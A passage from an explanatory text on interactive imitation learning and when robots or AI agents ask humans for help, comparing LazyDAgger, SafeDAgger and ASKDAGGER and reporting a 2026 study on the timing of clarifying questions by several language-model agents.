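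### Taking over for a stretch

A demonstrator who has already stopped her other work can take several actions before she hands back control. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to allow this. The robot asks for help when it predicts that its action would differ from the demonstrator's by more than the higher threshold. While she is in control, the robot compares her actions with those it would have taken, and it takes over again only when the difference falls below the lower threshold. SafeDAgger, the earlier method that LazyDAgger builds on, uses one threshold for both decisions and often takes back control too soon.

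Hoque and colleagues tested both methods on a robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with ten trials each:

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 | 8 |
| Switches of control | 53 | 21 |
| Supervisor's actions | 34 | 43 |

By their formula, LazyDAgger burdens the human less whenever a switch takes more than 0.28 times as long as an action, but in one of their simulations a switch had to take more than 7.6 times as long. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask for help when it should have, and longer stretches of human control can't prevent that.

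A question can also cover a whole skill, such as picking up an object at a certain point. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025), an uncertain robot shows the demonstrator its plan before it acts. She can approve the plan, demonstrate a better one, or relabel it as the right plan for a different command. For example, if she asked for the blue block and the robot planned to pick up the red one, the plan becomes a demonstration of picking up the red block. *ASKDAGGER* reports that this reduces the number of demonstrations she must give. It recommends the method only where questions are fairly infrequent, because a robot can't stop to explain each small movement. As with audited replies, she may approve a bad plan because she sees it before deciding for herself.

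### When to ask during a long task

A demonstrator who sees only one proposed action may be unable to judge its later consequences. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) gives the example of a tight flight connection, which looks reasonable by itself but limits the rest of the trip. A question at the start of a task could cover its overall aim, but the agent may not yet know which details will matter.

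In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They removed necessary information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the agents' work. The figures below, from one of their three benchmarks, show how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| When the agent got the missing information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
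|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Agents could partly make up for a missing input by exploring, but most of their work towards a wrong goal was wasted. Telling them about an input very late seems to have done more harm than good, although some of these results come from only a few tasks.

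In a separate test, the agents could ask questions themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50 percent, too late for an answer about the goal to be of much use.
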